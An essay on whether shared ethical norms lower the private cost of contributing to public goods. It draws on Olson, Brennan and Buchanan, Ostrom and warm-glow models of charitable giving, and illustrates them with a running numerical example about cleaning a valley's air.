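# Does a Shared Ethical Conception Reduce the Private Cost of Collective Action for Public Goods?

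## Public goods, free riding and the question about shared norms

A public good is a benefit, such as clean air, street lighting or national defence, that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. Because it is hard to exclude people who did not pay, each member has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. When many people free ride, the group gets less of the good than its members want, or none at all. Most proposed remedies rely on compulsion or reward. Another relies on morality, in the hope that people who share a view of what is good will help one another even when self-interest alone would not lead them to. Such a view might lower the private cost of acting for the public good, or it might only make people more willing to bear the same cost.

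### A thousand people and a hundred dollars

Suppose a thousand people live in a valley with dirty air. Each can give $100 to a fund for cleaning it, and each gift improves the air by an amount worth 50 cents to every resident. If only one woman gives, she pays $100 and gets back 50 cents' worth of cleaner air, which leaves her $99.50 worse off, while her neighbours gain $499.50 between them. If all thousand give, each pays $100 and receives a thousand times 50 cents, or $500, so everyone is $400 better off than if nobody had given.

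The $99.50 is her private cost, meaning what a person gives up by acting for the public good, minus her own share of the benefit her act produces. It doesn't include effort, blame or guilt, which people also call costs. If *k* other people give, a member who also gives ends with 0.50(*k* + 1) − 100 dollars and a member who keeps her money ends with 0.50*k* dollars, so the private cost of giving is $99.50 however many others give.

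| Others who give | Her result if she gives | Her result if she keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$99.50 | $0 |
| 199 | $0 | $99.50 |
| 599 | $200 | $299.50 |
| 999 | $400 | $499.50 |

In every row, she is $99.50 better off if she keeps the money. Yet all thousand people prefer everyone giving to no one giving. Game theorists call this a many-person prisoner's dilemma.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that tend to produce a free rider problem, and the valley meets all of them. What each member receives depends mainly on what others contribute, her own contribution costs her more than it returns to her, and her decision has little effect on theirs. If 600 people give, the other 400 ride free on them. The problem also exists if nobody gives, although nobody is then free riding, because there is no cleaner air to enjoy at others'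 expense.

A good is public for a particular group, which may be small, and it may harm people outside that group. A tariff that raises the price of steel is a public good for steelmakers, since they all sell at the higher price, but it harms everyone who buys steel. Many economists also require that one person's use of the good leave no less for others, as with a street light. The economist Mancur Olson did not require this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He required only that no one could feasibly withhold the good from any member of the group once some member had it.

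### Why a common interest does not move anyone by itself

Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone compels them or they receive a separate benefit for taking part. Social scientists before him had often assumed that people with a common interest would act to further it, much as a single person acts to further her own. In the valley, all the residents would gain if everyone gave rather than no one, but no resident faces that choice. Each decides only whether to give her own $100, with the other 999 residents' decisions fixed, and she loses by giving. Olson added that his conclusion holds even when the members agree unanimously about the common good and how to achieve it.

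Group size matters because it affects how much of a gift's benefit returns to the giver. If a $100 gift produces $500 in benefits, shared equally among four people, each gets $125, so any one of them would gain by paying alone. Among ten people, each gets $50. Nobody would pay alone, but everyone would notice if one person stopped, and the fear of setting off further withdrawals might keep everyone paying. Olson thought the outcome in mid-sized groups like this was indeterminate. Among a thousand people, one person's withdrawal costs each of the others 50 cents, and nobody changes plans because of it. In the dictionary article *collective action*, Olson (2008) extends the reasoning to a group of a million identical members, where someone who acts for the group receives a millionth of the benefit.

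Clean air complicates this a little, since a newcomer can breathe it without leaving less for anyone else, so adding people to the valley need not shrink anybody's 50 cents. The private cost of a gift then stays at $99.50 while its total benefit grows, so people have the same reason to hold back and the group loses more when they do. Larger groups also have to spend more on finding their members and bargaining with them. In the eighteenth century, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each knows the project will collapse if he drops out, whereas a thousand people will find it next to impossible, with each looking for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest.

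Olson rejected the argument that a sensible person will pay her share because, if she does not, others will reason as she does and the whole effort will fail. He compared her situation to that of farmers in a competitive market. When they all expand their output, the price falls for all of them. Each farmer can foresee this, but none holds back, because his own output is too small to affect what the others do. As further evidence, Olson noted that no major state in modern history had managed to finance itself by voluntary contributions, even though states can call on patriotism, a common culture and often a powerful ideology, and their citizens depend on the order they keep. This is good evidence that shared loyalty does not raise enough money to run a government, but weaker evidence that it raises nothing, since people who already pay taxes have less reason to give voluntarily as well.

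Olson went further and argued that even a completely unselfish member of a large group would not rationally contribute, because nobody would notice the difference. He likened such a person to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. But in the valley example, a $100 gift produces fifty cents of benefit for each of a thousand people. Each may not notice the fifty cents, but the total is $500, so a resident who counts her neighbours' dollars equally with her own has a good reason to give. Olson's claim is more plausible as psychology, since benefits spread so thinly may fail to move people, and in cases where a single contribution achieves nothing unless many others join in. The generous resident is still $99.50 poorer for having given, though her generosity gives her a reason to accept the loss.

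### Choosing within rules and choosing the rules

So far each resident has decided what to do under rules that leave her free to give or not. She might also ask whether those rules are the right ones. The choice of rules is the subject of constitutional political economy, a branch of economics that owes most to James Buchanan. Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, explains it through Buchanan's comparison with poker, where the players first settle the rules and then choose how to play their hands. Settling the rules is a constitutional choice. The term covers much more than written national constitutions. For example, a club makes a constitutional choice when it revises its by-laws.

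Suppose someone in the valley proposes a rule that everyone must give $100. This is a general rule, meaning that it binds every member of the group alike. To decide whether she wants it, each resident now has to compare a valley in which all thousand give with one in which none do. Under the rule she gives $100, but so does each of the other 999, and she comes out $400 ahead, so a purely selfish resident has reason to want the rule.

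The rule still needs enforcing, because each resident would save $99.50 by quietly breaking it. A penalty above that amount removes the temptation if officials catch every evader. If they catch only half, the penalty has to exceed $199 to deter someone who simply weighs the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this kind of remedy to Thomas Hobbes, who looked to a sovereign powerful enough to make peaceful conduct in everyone's interest. This remedy changes the consequences of people's actions but not their desires. Inspection and punishment also cost money that the group would have saved if people had contributed voluntarily. In the valley, the rule remains worth having as long as enforcement costs less than $400 per resident.

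### Who pays for the rule

A rule that compels everyone to give would therefore solve the problem in the example. But someone has to draft the rule, explain it to the neighbours, answer objections and get it adopted. Once it is in force, every resident gets her $400 whether or not she worked for it. The rule is itself a public good, so residents can free ride on the work of getting it adopted, just as they could on contributions to the fund.

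Suppose the campaign takes $5,000 worth of time and money. The rule is worth $400,000 to the valley as a whole, so the group would gain far more than it spends, but a resident who paid for the whole campaign herself would spend $5,000 to gain $400. The residents could instead contribute $5 each. If each $5 raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, it is worth 40 cents to the person who contributes it. Her private cost is then $4.60, so a selfish resident will still keep the $5. That cost is far less than $99.50, but only because the example assumes a cheap campaign.

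Olson made the same point about industries that seek help from government. A producer who would not cut his own output to raise the price for everyone has no better reason to pay for a lobby that wants the government to raise it. In *Governing the Commons*, a study of how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation works, Ostrom (1990) discussed a similar argument by the political scientist Robert Bates. He held that people may fail to supply a new set of rules even when all of them would gain equally from it, because each wants the gain without contributing. If they would gain unequally, they also have to agree on which rules to adopt. Enforcement raises the same free-rider problem. A worker who shuns a colleague for refusing to join the union bears the unpleasantness himself, while all the members benefit from a stronger union.

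Even so, people do sometimes write their own rules. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) described how each user of a shared resource weighs what she expects to gain from new rules against the time and effort of devising and agreeing on them, the short-term losses from changing her habits, and the continuing work of monitoring. Ostrom reported an analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by the farmers who used them and some by the national government. The farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more crops, after accounting for differences in terrain, size and the number of farmers. These results show that the incentive to free ride does not always prevent people from cooperating, but not that a very large group can do the same, because the systems were small or medium-sized and their users could talk to one another and keep watch on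 the water.

### A lower cost or a stronger motive

Moral conviction might lead someone to campaign for a rule at her own expense. The relevant kind is a shared ethical conception, which is a view of what is good or right that many people hold and that moves them to act. Agreement alone is not enough for this definition, because Olson expected large groups to do nothing even when their members agreed completely about the common good.

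A shared ethical conception could support collective action in two ways, both of which Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons*. First, people value certain acts in themselves, apart from their consequences. Someone who takes promises seriously will feel shame and guilt if she breaks one, which gives her an extra reason to act but doesn't reduce the cost of acting. Second, where many people share a norm against cheating, each has less to fear from the others, and the group can spend less on monitoring and punishment.

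Suppose a valley resident's sense of what is right would lead her to give up at most $60 of her own money. Giving to the fund costs her $99.50, so she keeps her $100. She would give if her conviction grew until she was willing to lose $120, or if her conviction stayed the same and her private cost fell to $40. For this one decision the two changes have the same result, and an economist could count the stronger conviction as a reduction in the cost of giving.

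A stronger conviction and a lower private cost have different effects when circumstances change. Suppose half of the resident's neighbours lose interest in clean air. She will go on giving if she gives because her own conviction has grown and it doesn't depend on theirs. But if she gives because their conduct lowered her cost, the cost will rise again and she will stop, even though her beliefs haven't changed. Or suppose the fund needs $200 from each person for the same improvement. Her private cost under the original arrangement is now $199.50, so a conviction worth $120 is no longer enough to make her give. The two changes also affect different people. A fall in cost to $40 brings in every resident whose conviction is worth $50, without persuading anyone. A stronger conviction in one resident doesn't make a half-hearted neighbour more likely to give, and a resident with no conviction will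 keep her money as long as giving costs her anything.

Anyone who wants more support for a good rule therefore needs to know whether shared convictions lower the private cost of supporting it or only strengthen the motive. If they lower the cost, it makes sense to find and protect the arrangements under which they do so. If they only strengthen the motive, reformers will have to rely on persuasion and keep their demands modest. Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan held that people may act on a shared norm when the private cost is low, as it is when they choose general rules. That answer leaves uncertain how much of the low cost comes from sharing the norm and how much from the kind of choice.

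## Brennan and Buchanan's argument for shared norms in constitutional choice

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made their case for shared norms in chapter 9 of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), where they asked whether a democracy can reform its basic rules peacefully. They saw three obstacles. First, people can often foresee who will lose from a new rule, and the losers will resist unless the winners compensate them. Second, the winners may refuse to pay. In a country considering land reform, people who expect to receive land may regard the existing estates as unjust, or hope that a friendly majority will soon seize them without compensation. Third, even a reform that benefits everyone needs people to design it and argue for it at their own expense. Brennan and Buchanan suggested that this free-rider problem might be the hardest to overcome.

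Their answer to it has seven steps:

1. Better general rules are a public good, so self-interested people will leave the work of designing and promoting them to others.
2. Anyone who hopes for deliberate and peaceful reform has to assume that some people act on a moral motive.
3. Such a motive can explain reform only if many people share one conception of what is good or right.
4. People who value the public good also value their private interests, so their conduct depends on what it costs them to serve the public good.
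5. Within existing rules, that cost is often too high for the amount of good a person can do.
6. General rules apply to everyone, so a person choosing among them has much less private advantage to set against the public advantage.
7. The same person may therefore follow her own interest within the rules and a shared norm when she chooses the rules.

### Why self-interest does not supply the reform

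Brennan and Buchanan accepted that self-interest explains much of what parties, bureaucracies and pressure groups do, but denied that it explains why anyone would work on rules that benefit everybody alike. An inventor can patent an invention, and an entrepreneur keeps the profits of a new business. A citizen who drafts a better constitution can expect no comparable reward, because nobody owns a share of the gains from it.

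Self-interest does give people a reason to work on rules that favour them. As Vanberg points out, the players of a game all gain from rules that make it a better game, but each is tempted to lobby for rules that give him an advantage. A steelmaker who would do nothing for a fairer tax system may spend heavily on lobbying for a tariff. Some people also profit from promoting general rules. A politician may win an election by promising tax reform, and an academic may build a career on it, so not every reformer needs a moral motive. But they need voters and readers who care about the reform, and self-interest gives those people little reason to care.

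Brennan and Buchanan saw only two ways for basic rules to change without a moral motive. A group could impose new rules for its own benefit, or the rules could change slowly through unplanned cultural evolution. They refused to count the first as reform. They distrusted the second because nothing guarantees that unplanned change will be for the better, and they thought economists who taught otherwise had done great damage. They therefore argued that peaceful reform requires a moral motive, but at this point they offered no evidence that people have one.

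### Why people need a common conception of the good

An economist cannot predict what people will do just from knowing that they want to do good. Of three valley residents trying to do good, one may campaign for a compulsory $100 contribution, another for a ban on wood stoves, and a third against both because she thinks people should heat their homes as they like. Brennan and Buchanan credited the economist David Levy with the point that when people's ideas of the good differ widely, their efforts amount to little more than random departures from self-interest. They therefore made the stronger assumption that people want to do good and agree on what it is.

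Disagreement makes conduct hard to predict and wastes effort, since the residents' campaigns partly cancel out. Both problems are severe only when opinions vary widely. If 400 residents wanted the compulsory contribution and 300 wanted the ban, an observer could predict two campaigns, and either might succeed. Brennan and Buchanan allowed for this by asking that a large number of people, not necessarily everyone, hold the norm.

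They also restricted the norm's content. The public good had to be whatever state of affairs emerges when free individuals deal with one another, not an ideal taken from religion or Marx. Levy's point doesn't support this restriction, because a devout village with a single creed shares a conception of the good as fully as any liberal society does. The restriction comes from a principle that runs through Buchanan's work and that Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, calls normative individualism. On this view, individuals are the only source of value, and rules are legitimate only if the people living under them agree to them. Someone who rejects normative individualism can still accept the seven steps and give the norm a different content.

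### How much weight the public good gets

Brennan and Buchanan argued that a person can value the public good but value her own interests more, which would explain why the valley still has dirty air even if its residents value the public good. How far she serves the public then depends on the relative cost, which is what she gives up for each unit of public good she brings about. Relative cost can fall even if the private cost stays the same or rises.

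Dold and Petersen (2021), in *Stability of the liberal order, moral learning, and constitutional choice*, express the trade-off as a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to whatever a person prefers:

*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, *R*ᵢ) = *f*ᵢ(πᵢ) + θᵢ*g*ᵢ(*R*ᵢ)

For a person *i*, πᵢ is her private share and *R*ᵢ is her "public regardingness", or concern for the public good. The functions *f* and *g* turn these into satisfaction, and θᵢ is the moral weight she gives to the public part. Dold and Petersen wrote this formula. Brennan and Buchanan made their argument in words, and remarked that Howard Margolis's difficulties in formalizing a model of this kind showed how large the task was.

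In the valley example, *f* can count a resident's own dollars and *g* the dollars her neighbours gain. She gives $100 to the fund only if θ is above 99.50/499.50, or about 0.20, so a neighbour's dollar must matter to her at least a fifth as much as her own. Giving $5 to the campaign for a compulsory contribution has a private cost of $4.60 and an expected gain to her neighbours of $399.60, so she contributes if θ is above 4.60/399.60, or about 0.012. A resident whose θ is 0.05 will therefore keep her $100 but give $5 to the campaign, with the same moral outlook in both decisions.

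The result depends heavily on how much her $5 can achieve. If it raised the chance of success by one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a thousand, she would lose almost $5, while her neighbours' expected gain would be about $4. She would then contribute only if she valued a dollar for them more than a dollar for herself.

Dold and Petersen also make θ depend on other people. In their version, a resident gives the public good more weight when she expects her neighbours to do so too, which they write as θᵢ = *e*ᵢ(θⱼ) for every other person *j*. They attribute the idea to Brennan and Buchanan, whose discussion of norms doesn't contain it. The nearest passage there is about a taxpayer who is willing to pay if he knows that others will, whatever those others' convictions.

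Because the formula adds the private and moral parts, it assumes that changing someone's private payoff doesn't affect her moral motive. Dold and Petersen doubt this. They cite work by the economist Samuel Bowles showing that payments and penalties sometimes weaken people's moral motives, so a rule with penalties might weaken the convictions that led people to adopt it. Incentives can also strengthen moral motives. Bowles describes how Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags after a public debate about the harm they did, and their use fell by 94 percent within two weeks. Dold and Petersen think the tax and moral concern reinforced each other. They may be right, but shoppers who cared only about the tax would also have stopped using the bags.

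### A $100 tax and a $50 gift

Brennan and Buchanan illustrated their claim about general rules with a dispute over welfare. Opponents of government aid to the poor sometimes argue that anyone who wants to help can give to charity, so people who favour taxes for the purpose must want to force others to pay. Brennan and Buchanan thought this was probably true of some supporters, but not necessarily of all. A man might willingly pay $100 under a tax scheme if he knows that everyone in a similar position will pay the same. Without the scheme, he might give only $50, or less, to a private charity with the same purpose.

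The principle behind the example is that people may agree to bear together a cost that none of them would bear alone. Brennan and Buchanan called this principle elementary in welfare economics and said that economists had widely recognized it since William Baumol emphasized it in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of the State* (1952).

The man's private cost is higher under the tax, since he gives up $100 instead of $50, but he gets far more help for the poor in return. If ten thousand people in his position pay, the scheme raises $1 million, while his private gift adds $50. His relative cost is therefore much lower, as long as his agreement makes some difference to whether the scheme goes ahead. Resentment could explain his agreement equally well. He may object to paying when people as rich as he is give nothing, and the tax removes that grievance however much it raises.

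The taxpayer also faces a harder choice than the valley residents. The compulsory contribution leaves each resident $400 better off, so she has both selfish and moral reasons to support it, and the norm only has to outweigh the effort of campaigning. The taxpayer is $100 poorer even when everyone pays, so his concern for the poor has to outweigh that loss. Brennan and Buchanan concluded that a shared norm has much less "work to do" in constitutional choice than elsewhere, but this fits the valley better than it fits their own example.

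### What lowers the cost

Brennan and Buchanan argued that serving the public good costs a person little in constitutional choice because the rules apply to everyone. A compulsory contribution would bind a valley resident as well as her neighbours, so she can't save $99.50 by opposing it. She may still free ride by leaving the campaign to them. But in Brennan and Buchanan's account, she does so mostly because she has too little at stake to bother, and seldom because she would gain by opposing the rule. A norm then has to overcome her indifference, which is easier than overcoming the temptation to keep $99.50.

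A rule can bind everyone alike and still affect people very differently. A ban on wood stoves applies to every household but burdens only those that own one, so stove owners have a private reason to fight it. Brennan and Buchanan conceded that such interests may remain in any constitutional choice. These interests matter less when people cannot foresee how a rule will affect them personally.

Dold and Petersen read the same passage differently, taking Brennan and Buchanan to mean that the relative cost of public regardingness falls when people already share norms before they choose their rules. Their formula supports this if relative cost means a person's loss compared with the value she herself places on the public gain. When her neighbours care more, her θ rises, so the same loss weighs less against the public gain. But she still loses the same number of dollars. Her motive has become stronger,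 but it will weaken if her neighbours' convictions do.

A general rule lowers the private cost, while a shared norm directs people's efforts towards a single rule. If all thousand residents believe that everyone ought to give, but no rule requires it, a gift to the fund still costs each of them $99.50. If someone instead proposes a compulsory contribution to residents who share no norm, the private cost of supporting it is as low as before, but those willing to work for the common good will work for different rules.

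Sharing a norm might still lower the private cost in another way. For instance, residents who agree about what is right may need less persuading, which would leave less work for everyone who campaigns. Neither Brennan and Buchanan nor Dold and Petersen develop that possibility.

### A duty to take part

In *The Ethics of Constitutional Order* (1989), Buchanan argued that each citizen has an ethical obligation to join, directly or indirectly, in a continuing discussion of the rules they live under. He called this the ethic of constitutional citizenship. In a passage that Vanberg quotes, he explained that someone may be honest, tolerant and respectful in all her dealings and still fail in this duty because she does nothing to maintain or improve the constitution. Buchanan feared that if citizens neglected their rules, the rules would decay or unprincipled people would exploit them.

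A sense of duty could overcome the indifference that Brennan and Buchanan described by strengthening citizens' motive to participate, but it does not lower the private cost of participating. It also does not tell citizens which rules to support. Two conscientious citizens may campaign for opposite reforms, so even if everyone accepts the duty, citizens' efforts could remain as scattered as Levy feared.

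Some of these disagreements have nothing to do with ethics. In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) divided a person's preference for a rule into an interest, which is what she wants, and a theory, which is her view of how the rule will work. Two valley residents may both want cleaner air but disagree about the compulsory contribution, because one expects the fund to clean the air and the other expects officials to waste the money. They suggested that the idea of politics as a social contract mainly concerns agreement between people's interests, while the idea of politics as a dialogue mainly concerns their theories.

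An offer of compensation will not persuade the sceptical resident that the fund would work, though evidence from another valley might. Her disagreement with her neighbour also shows a gap in the 1985 argument. Brennan and Buchanan wanted a single conception of the good so that people's efforts would support the same reform, but people who share such a conception can still disagree about a rule if they hold different theories of what it will do.

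### Where the norm comes from

Dold and Petersen's main objection is that Buchanan never explained how people acquire the norm. He held that a free society needs citizens with a "constitutional attitude", which Dold and Petersen interpret as a sense of responsibility for the rules. They argue that he lacked a theory of moral learning, an account of how people come to examine and change their own reasons for acting. This gap matters even when the private cost of acting on a norm is small, because in Dold and Petersen's formula someone whose θ is zero will refuse to bear it.

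Buchanan offered partial answers in a 1979 essay. He looked to education, which can help people imagine different lives and judge between them. He thought that a person who can picture herself becoming better would find it relatively easy to picture better rules for her society. Dold and Petersen reply that he concentrated on people's cognitive abilities and neglected their motives and social surroundings. The two kinds of improvement also differ because a person keeps much of the gain from improving her own character but shares the gain from improving the rules with everybody.

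A year earlier, Buchanan had recommended decentralization. He thought people were more likely to act for the public good when they dealt with fewer others, and he blamed mobility, the growth of cities, national markets and central government for weakening moral communities. Decentralization could work without improving anyone's morals, because each person has more influence in a small group, as Olson's reasoning about group size would also suggest. But it can't help with rules that must apply nationally, such as those for a national currency, which still need supporters among millions of people.

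Dold and Petersen put more weight on public discussion and political participation. They follow Aristotle in holding that people become virtuous by practising virtue, and they cite experiments in which discussion made people cooperate more when their own interests conflicted with the group's. These experiments are indirect evidence about constitutional choice, since people may cooperate more within a given set of rules without taking an interest in changing them.

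Brennan and Buchanan thought history also helps form a constitutional attitude. People who have long lived under effective limits on government are more willing to seek broad agreement on new rules, because they have learned to distinguish changing the rules from winning under them. Brennan and Buchanan noted the irony that reform is therefore easiest where governments are already under some control. Where a majority can do as it likes, its members have little reason to seek anyone else's consent, and citizens have had little chance to acquire this attitude.

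At the end of their book, Brennan and Buchanan hoped for a new "civic religion", a common outlook that would revive the eighteenth century's scepticism about government and draw attention to the rules that restrain it. Academics would first have to agree on what was wrong with democratic politics, since Brennan and Buchanan did not expect politicians or ordinary citizens to become constitutional reformers without ideas from scholars. They saw an encouraging start in the debates of the 1970s and 1980s about rules for public finance and money. But they don't explain why the public would come to care about what academics taught. Their civic religion is also narrower than a concern for the public good. A citizen who thinks that her government does too little could accept their whole argument about shared norms and still reject that religion.

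## What counts as a private cost, and which costs a norm can change

Whether a shared norm lowers the private cost of acting for the public good depends on what "cost" means. People use the word in at least five senses, and all of them can apply to a valley resident who is thinking about cleaning the air.

| Sense of cost | Example from the valley |
|---|---|
| Outlay | $100 given to the fund |
| Outlay minus her own share of the benefit | $99.50, after 50 cents' worth of cleaner air |
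| Expected cost when her act may change nothing | $4.60, if $5 given to the campaign adds one chance in a thousand of a rule worth $400 to her |
| Learning, bargaining and monitoring | Evenings spent settling the terms of a rule and checking who has paid |
| Guilt or lost standing | How she feels, or what her neighbours think of her, if she keeps her money |

Her private cost is the $99.50 or, where the result is uncertain, the $4.60.

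### Money, chances and effort

The fund's requested contribution is $100 whatever a resident believes, so a norm can't change the outlay. A norm could lower it if residents were splitting a fixed bill. If 500 residents split a $50,000 bill for filters, each pays $100. If a shared norm brings in the other 500, each pays $50, though anything else that brought them in would save the same amount.

The 50 cents she gets back could also grow. Suppose the fund can afford a better machine once 900 people give, and her $100 then cleans twice as much air. She gets back $1, so her private cost falls to $99. If a norm led the other 900 to give, it caused that reduction. But in a group of a thousand, the saving is nearly always small, because she receives only a thousandth of the benefit her gift produces.

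A norm can push the expected cost of joining the campaign either way. She spends the $5 whether or not it makes a difference. If the campaign has so few supporters that it will fail, or so many that it will win without her, her money achieves almost nothing and she loses nearly the whole $5. If the result is close and her $5 adds one chance in two hundred, she loses $3. (A voter who backs a tax is in a different position, since she pays it only if it passes.)

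A shared norm reduces costs most where it makes work unnecessary, such as the monitoring that Ostrom described. Carden, Caskey and Kessler (2021), in *Going Far by Going Together*, draw a similar point about the work ethic from Buchanan's *Ethics and Economic Progress* (1994). They also cite a survey of employees at more than a thousand American firms, in which perceived integrity was associated with higher productivity and profits. This is only a correlation, and employees may rate a firm's integrity more highly because the firm is doing well.

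A norm lowers a person's private cost of contributing only if the saving depends on her contributing. Suppose the compulsory contribution needs inspectors, who cost $20 per resident, and a norm against cheating lets the valley manage with a quarter as many. The rule is now worth $395 to each resident instead of $380. But she gets the extra $15 whether or not she pays her own contribution, so paying is no cheaper for her. A volunteer organizer, by contrast, keeps the time she saves. She may need forty evenings to settle a rule among people with rival ideas of fairness but only ten among people who agree, so their agreement lowers her private cost.

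Norms also need upkeep. Buchanan thought that everyone gains from other people's honesty and diligence, and so has a reason to "pay the preacher", that is, to support the institutions that persuade people to behave well. He conceded that people may free ride on this too. The valley's residents have to subtract the cost of preaching from the $15 saved on inspectors, and each would rather the others paid for it.

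### Satisfaction and guilt

Let *w* be the dollar value a resident places on the satisfaction of having done right. She gives only if *w* is more than $99.50, however many others give. If *w* is $120, giving leaves her $20.50 better off by her own reckoning. The norm outweighs her private cost but doesn't reduce it, since she is still $99.50 worse off in money and clean air.

Guilt can lead to the same decision. Suppose a neighbour takes no satisfaction in giving, but gives because he would otherwise feel guilt equivalent to losing $120. Leaving aside what they gain from other people's gifts, she is $20.50 better off than she would be in a valley without the norm, and he is $99.50 worse off, because his gift only spares him guilt that the norm created. The threat of lost standing works in much the same way, but only if neighbours would notice that he hadn't given.

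Carden and colleagues retell a story of Buchanan's that fits the neighbour's case. One weekend in 1987 he wanted to watch fifteen hours of playoff football, but he would have felt guilty sitting idle for so long, so he cracked walnuts while he watched. His work ethic made idleness less enjoyable, without making the walnuts any easier to crack.

### Two models of moral giving

In the economist's older model of charity, a giver cares about her own consumption *x* and the total supply of the public good *G*, so her utility is *U* = *u*(*x*, *G*). Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, point out that this model leads to absurd conclusions, among them that only a sliver of the population should give to a charity. Most households give something every year. James Andreoni had proposed a remedy in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and developed it in *Impure Altruism and Donations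 to Public Goods* (1990). He added the gift itself, *g*:

*U* = *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*)

The giver now benefits both from the gift's addition to the public good and from the private pleasure of giving, which Andreoni called warm glow. Her budget is still *x* + *g* = *m*, where *x* is what she spends on herself, *g* is her gift and *m* is her income, so every dollar she gives is a dollar she can't spend on herself. The model doesn't specify where the pleasure comes from. Andreoni and Payne call warm glow something of a black box, since it may stand for sympathy, guilt, obedience to a norm or a wish for approval.

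Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg (2003), in *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation*, gave the ethical part more structure. People in their model want to think of themselves as responsible, and they judge themselves by comparing what they do with what they believe would be ideal. Bruvoll and Nyborg (2002), in *On the value of households' recycling efforts*, write the model for a person who sorts her household waste:

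*U* = *u*(*c*, *l*, *G*, *S*), where *S* = *S*(*g* − *g*\*)

Here *c* is consumption, *l* is leisure, *G* is the quality of the environment and *S* is her self-image. Her contribution is *g*, and *g*\* is the contribution she considers ideal. Her self-image improves as she approaches *g*\* and stops improving once she gets there. To find *g*\*, she asks how much sorting would be best if everyone did the same amount. At that ideal, the leisure lost in one more hour of sorting is worth the same as the environmental gain to the whole population. But when she decides how much to sort, she weighs the lost hour against her own share of that gain plus the improvement in her self-image. She therefore always does somewhat less than she thinks ideal.

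Suppose each of the valley's 1,000 residents may give the fund any amount up to $100. Each dollar given is worth half a cent to every resident, so if everyone gave one more dollar, each would get $5 back, and the ideal gift is the full $100. Suppose also that falling short of the ideal by *d* dollars damages a resident's self-image by *d*²/100 dollars. An extra dollar costs her 99.5 cents after her own share of the benefit, so she stops at $50.25, where giving another dollar would reduce the damage by less than that. Now suppose the fund raises the ceiling, and with it the ideal, to $120. She gives $70.25, falls short by as much as before, and is $19.90 poorer after her own share of the benefit. But if the other 999 residents respond as she does, their extra gifts bring her $99.90 worth of cleaner air, and she comes out $80 ahead.

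Bruvoll and Nyborg derive the general result for a legal norm that nobody enforces:

d*U*/d*g*\* = *u*<sub>G</sub> · d*G*<sub>−1</sub>/d*g*\* − *u*<sub>S</sub>*S*′

The first term is her benefit from other people's extra effort, and the second is the loss she suffers because the standard has moved away from her. They argue that a policy also has a social cost when it raises effort by changing people's own moral ideals. In this model, a more demanding norm makes each person give up more, and she gains only because other people follow it too.

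### Whether the difference is only verbal

In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as fixed and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Someone who accepts this could say that a moral upbringing lowers the price of self-respect. If any change of taste can be redescribed as a change in price, asking whether a norm lowers a cost or strengthens a motive seems pointless.

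Bruvoll and Nyborg argue that people may prefer to sort their rubbish once a norm is in place, yet could have been better off before the norm became stricter. Similarly, the valley resident gives $70.25 voluntarily but would be $19.90 worse off if nobody else had responded to the new ideal. Bruvoll and Nyborg were answering a closely related argument from analysts who had left voluntary recycling out of the costs of waste treatment, reasoning that people who choose to sort must prefer to do so.

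Describing a stronger conviction as a lower cost does no harm for a single decision, because both lead to the same choice. Their effects differ only when something changes, such as the outlay.

Andreoni and Payne report many estimates that put the price elasticity of giving close to −1, which means that a 1 percent fall in the price of giving raises gifts by about 1 percent. Suppose tax relief cuts the price of a one-dollar gift from a dollar to 80 cents. Someone who used to give $100 will now give about $125, which still costs her about $100. If a moral appeal persuaded her to give $125 without the tax relief, the charity would receive the same amount, but she would pay the full $125.

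Anonymous experiments can test whether people give to win the good opinion of others. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) gave each of 85 students $40 or $46 and let them spend part of it on books for a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The experiment was double-blind, and each decision was identified only by a claim-check number. The students gave $20.82 on average, and only one of them never gave anything. So people will give a good deal when nobody can connect the gift to them. The experiment had no public version, so it doesn't show how much more they would have given with others watching.

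### Replacing gifts with taxes

A tax can fund a public good that the taxpayer already gives to. Each dollar of tax should reduce her gift by a dollar if she cares only about her own consumption and the total supply of the good, and by less if she also values giving itself.

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), Andreoni put students into groups of three and let each contribute up to seven tokens to a common pot. Given the payoffs, purely selfish players would settle on three tokens each, although all would do better with six. In some sessions, a "tax" first put in two tokens for every player. Players who cared only about the payoffs would have cut their own contributions by two tokens. The students actually cut them by 1.43 on average, or 71.5 percent of the tax. In the last round of each four-round game, the figure rose to 84 percent, which suggests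 that some of the earlier generosity was meant to encourage partners to cooperate.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues ran a similar test with the children's books. A foundation had promised a fixed sum for each child, and the experimenters measured how students' giving changed when $6 was moved from their own money to the foundation's gift. When the foundation's gift started at $4, students gave 94 cents less for every dollar moved, which is statistically indistinguishable from a full dollar. When it started at $28, they gave 77 cents less. The evidence that these responses differ is moderate (a p-value of 0.07 after adjusting for students who gave nothing or everything). A child with no books needs them badly, but once other people have paid for a good supply, the reason to give has more to do with the act of giving itself. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that, for someone with $40, warm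 glow is practically the only reason to give an extra dollar once others have given about $62. Warm glow may therefore be what keeps people giving in a large group, where other people's gifts add up to far more than any one person's.

Faias and Moreno-García (2025) show that warm glow can in theory coexist with complete displacement, so finding complete displacement would not rule it out. An experiment by Crumpler and Grossman, described by Andreoni and Payne, provides more direct evidence. Every dollar a participant gave replaced a dollar of the experimenter's, so the charity received the same total however much participants gave, and 57 percent still gave. In another experiment, by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, gifts fell by the full amount of a tax or not at all, depending on how the experimenters described the tax.

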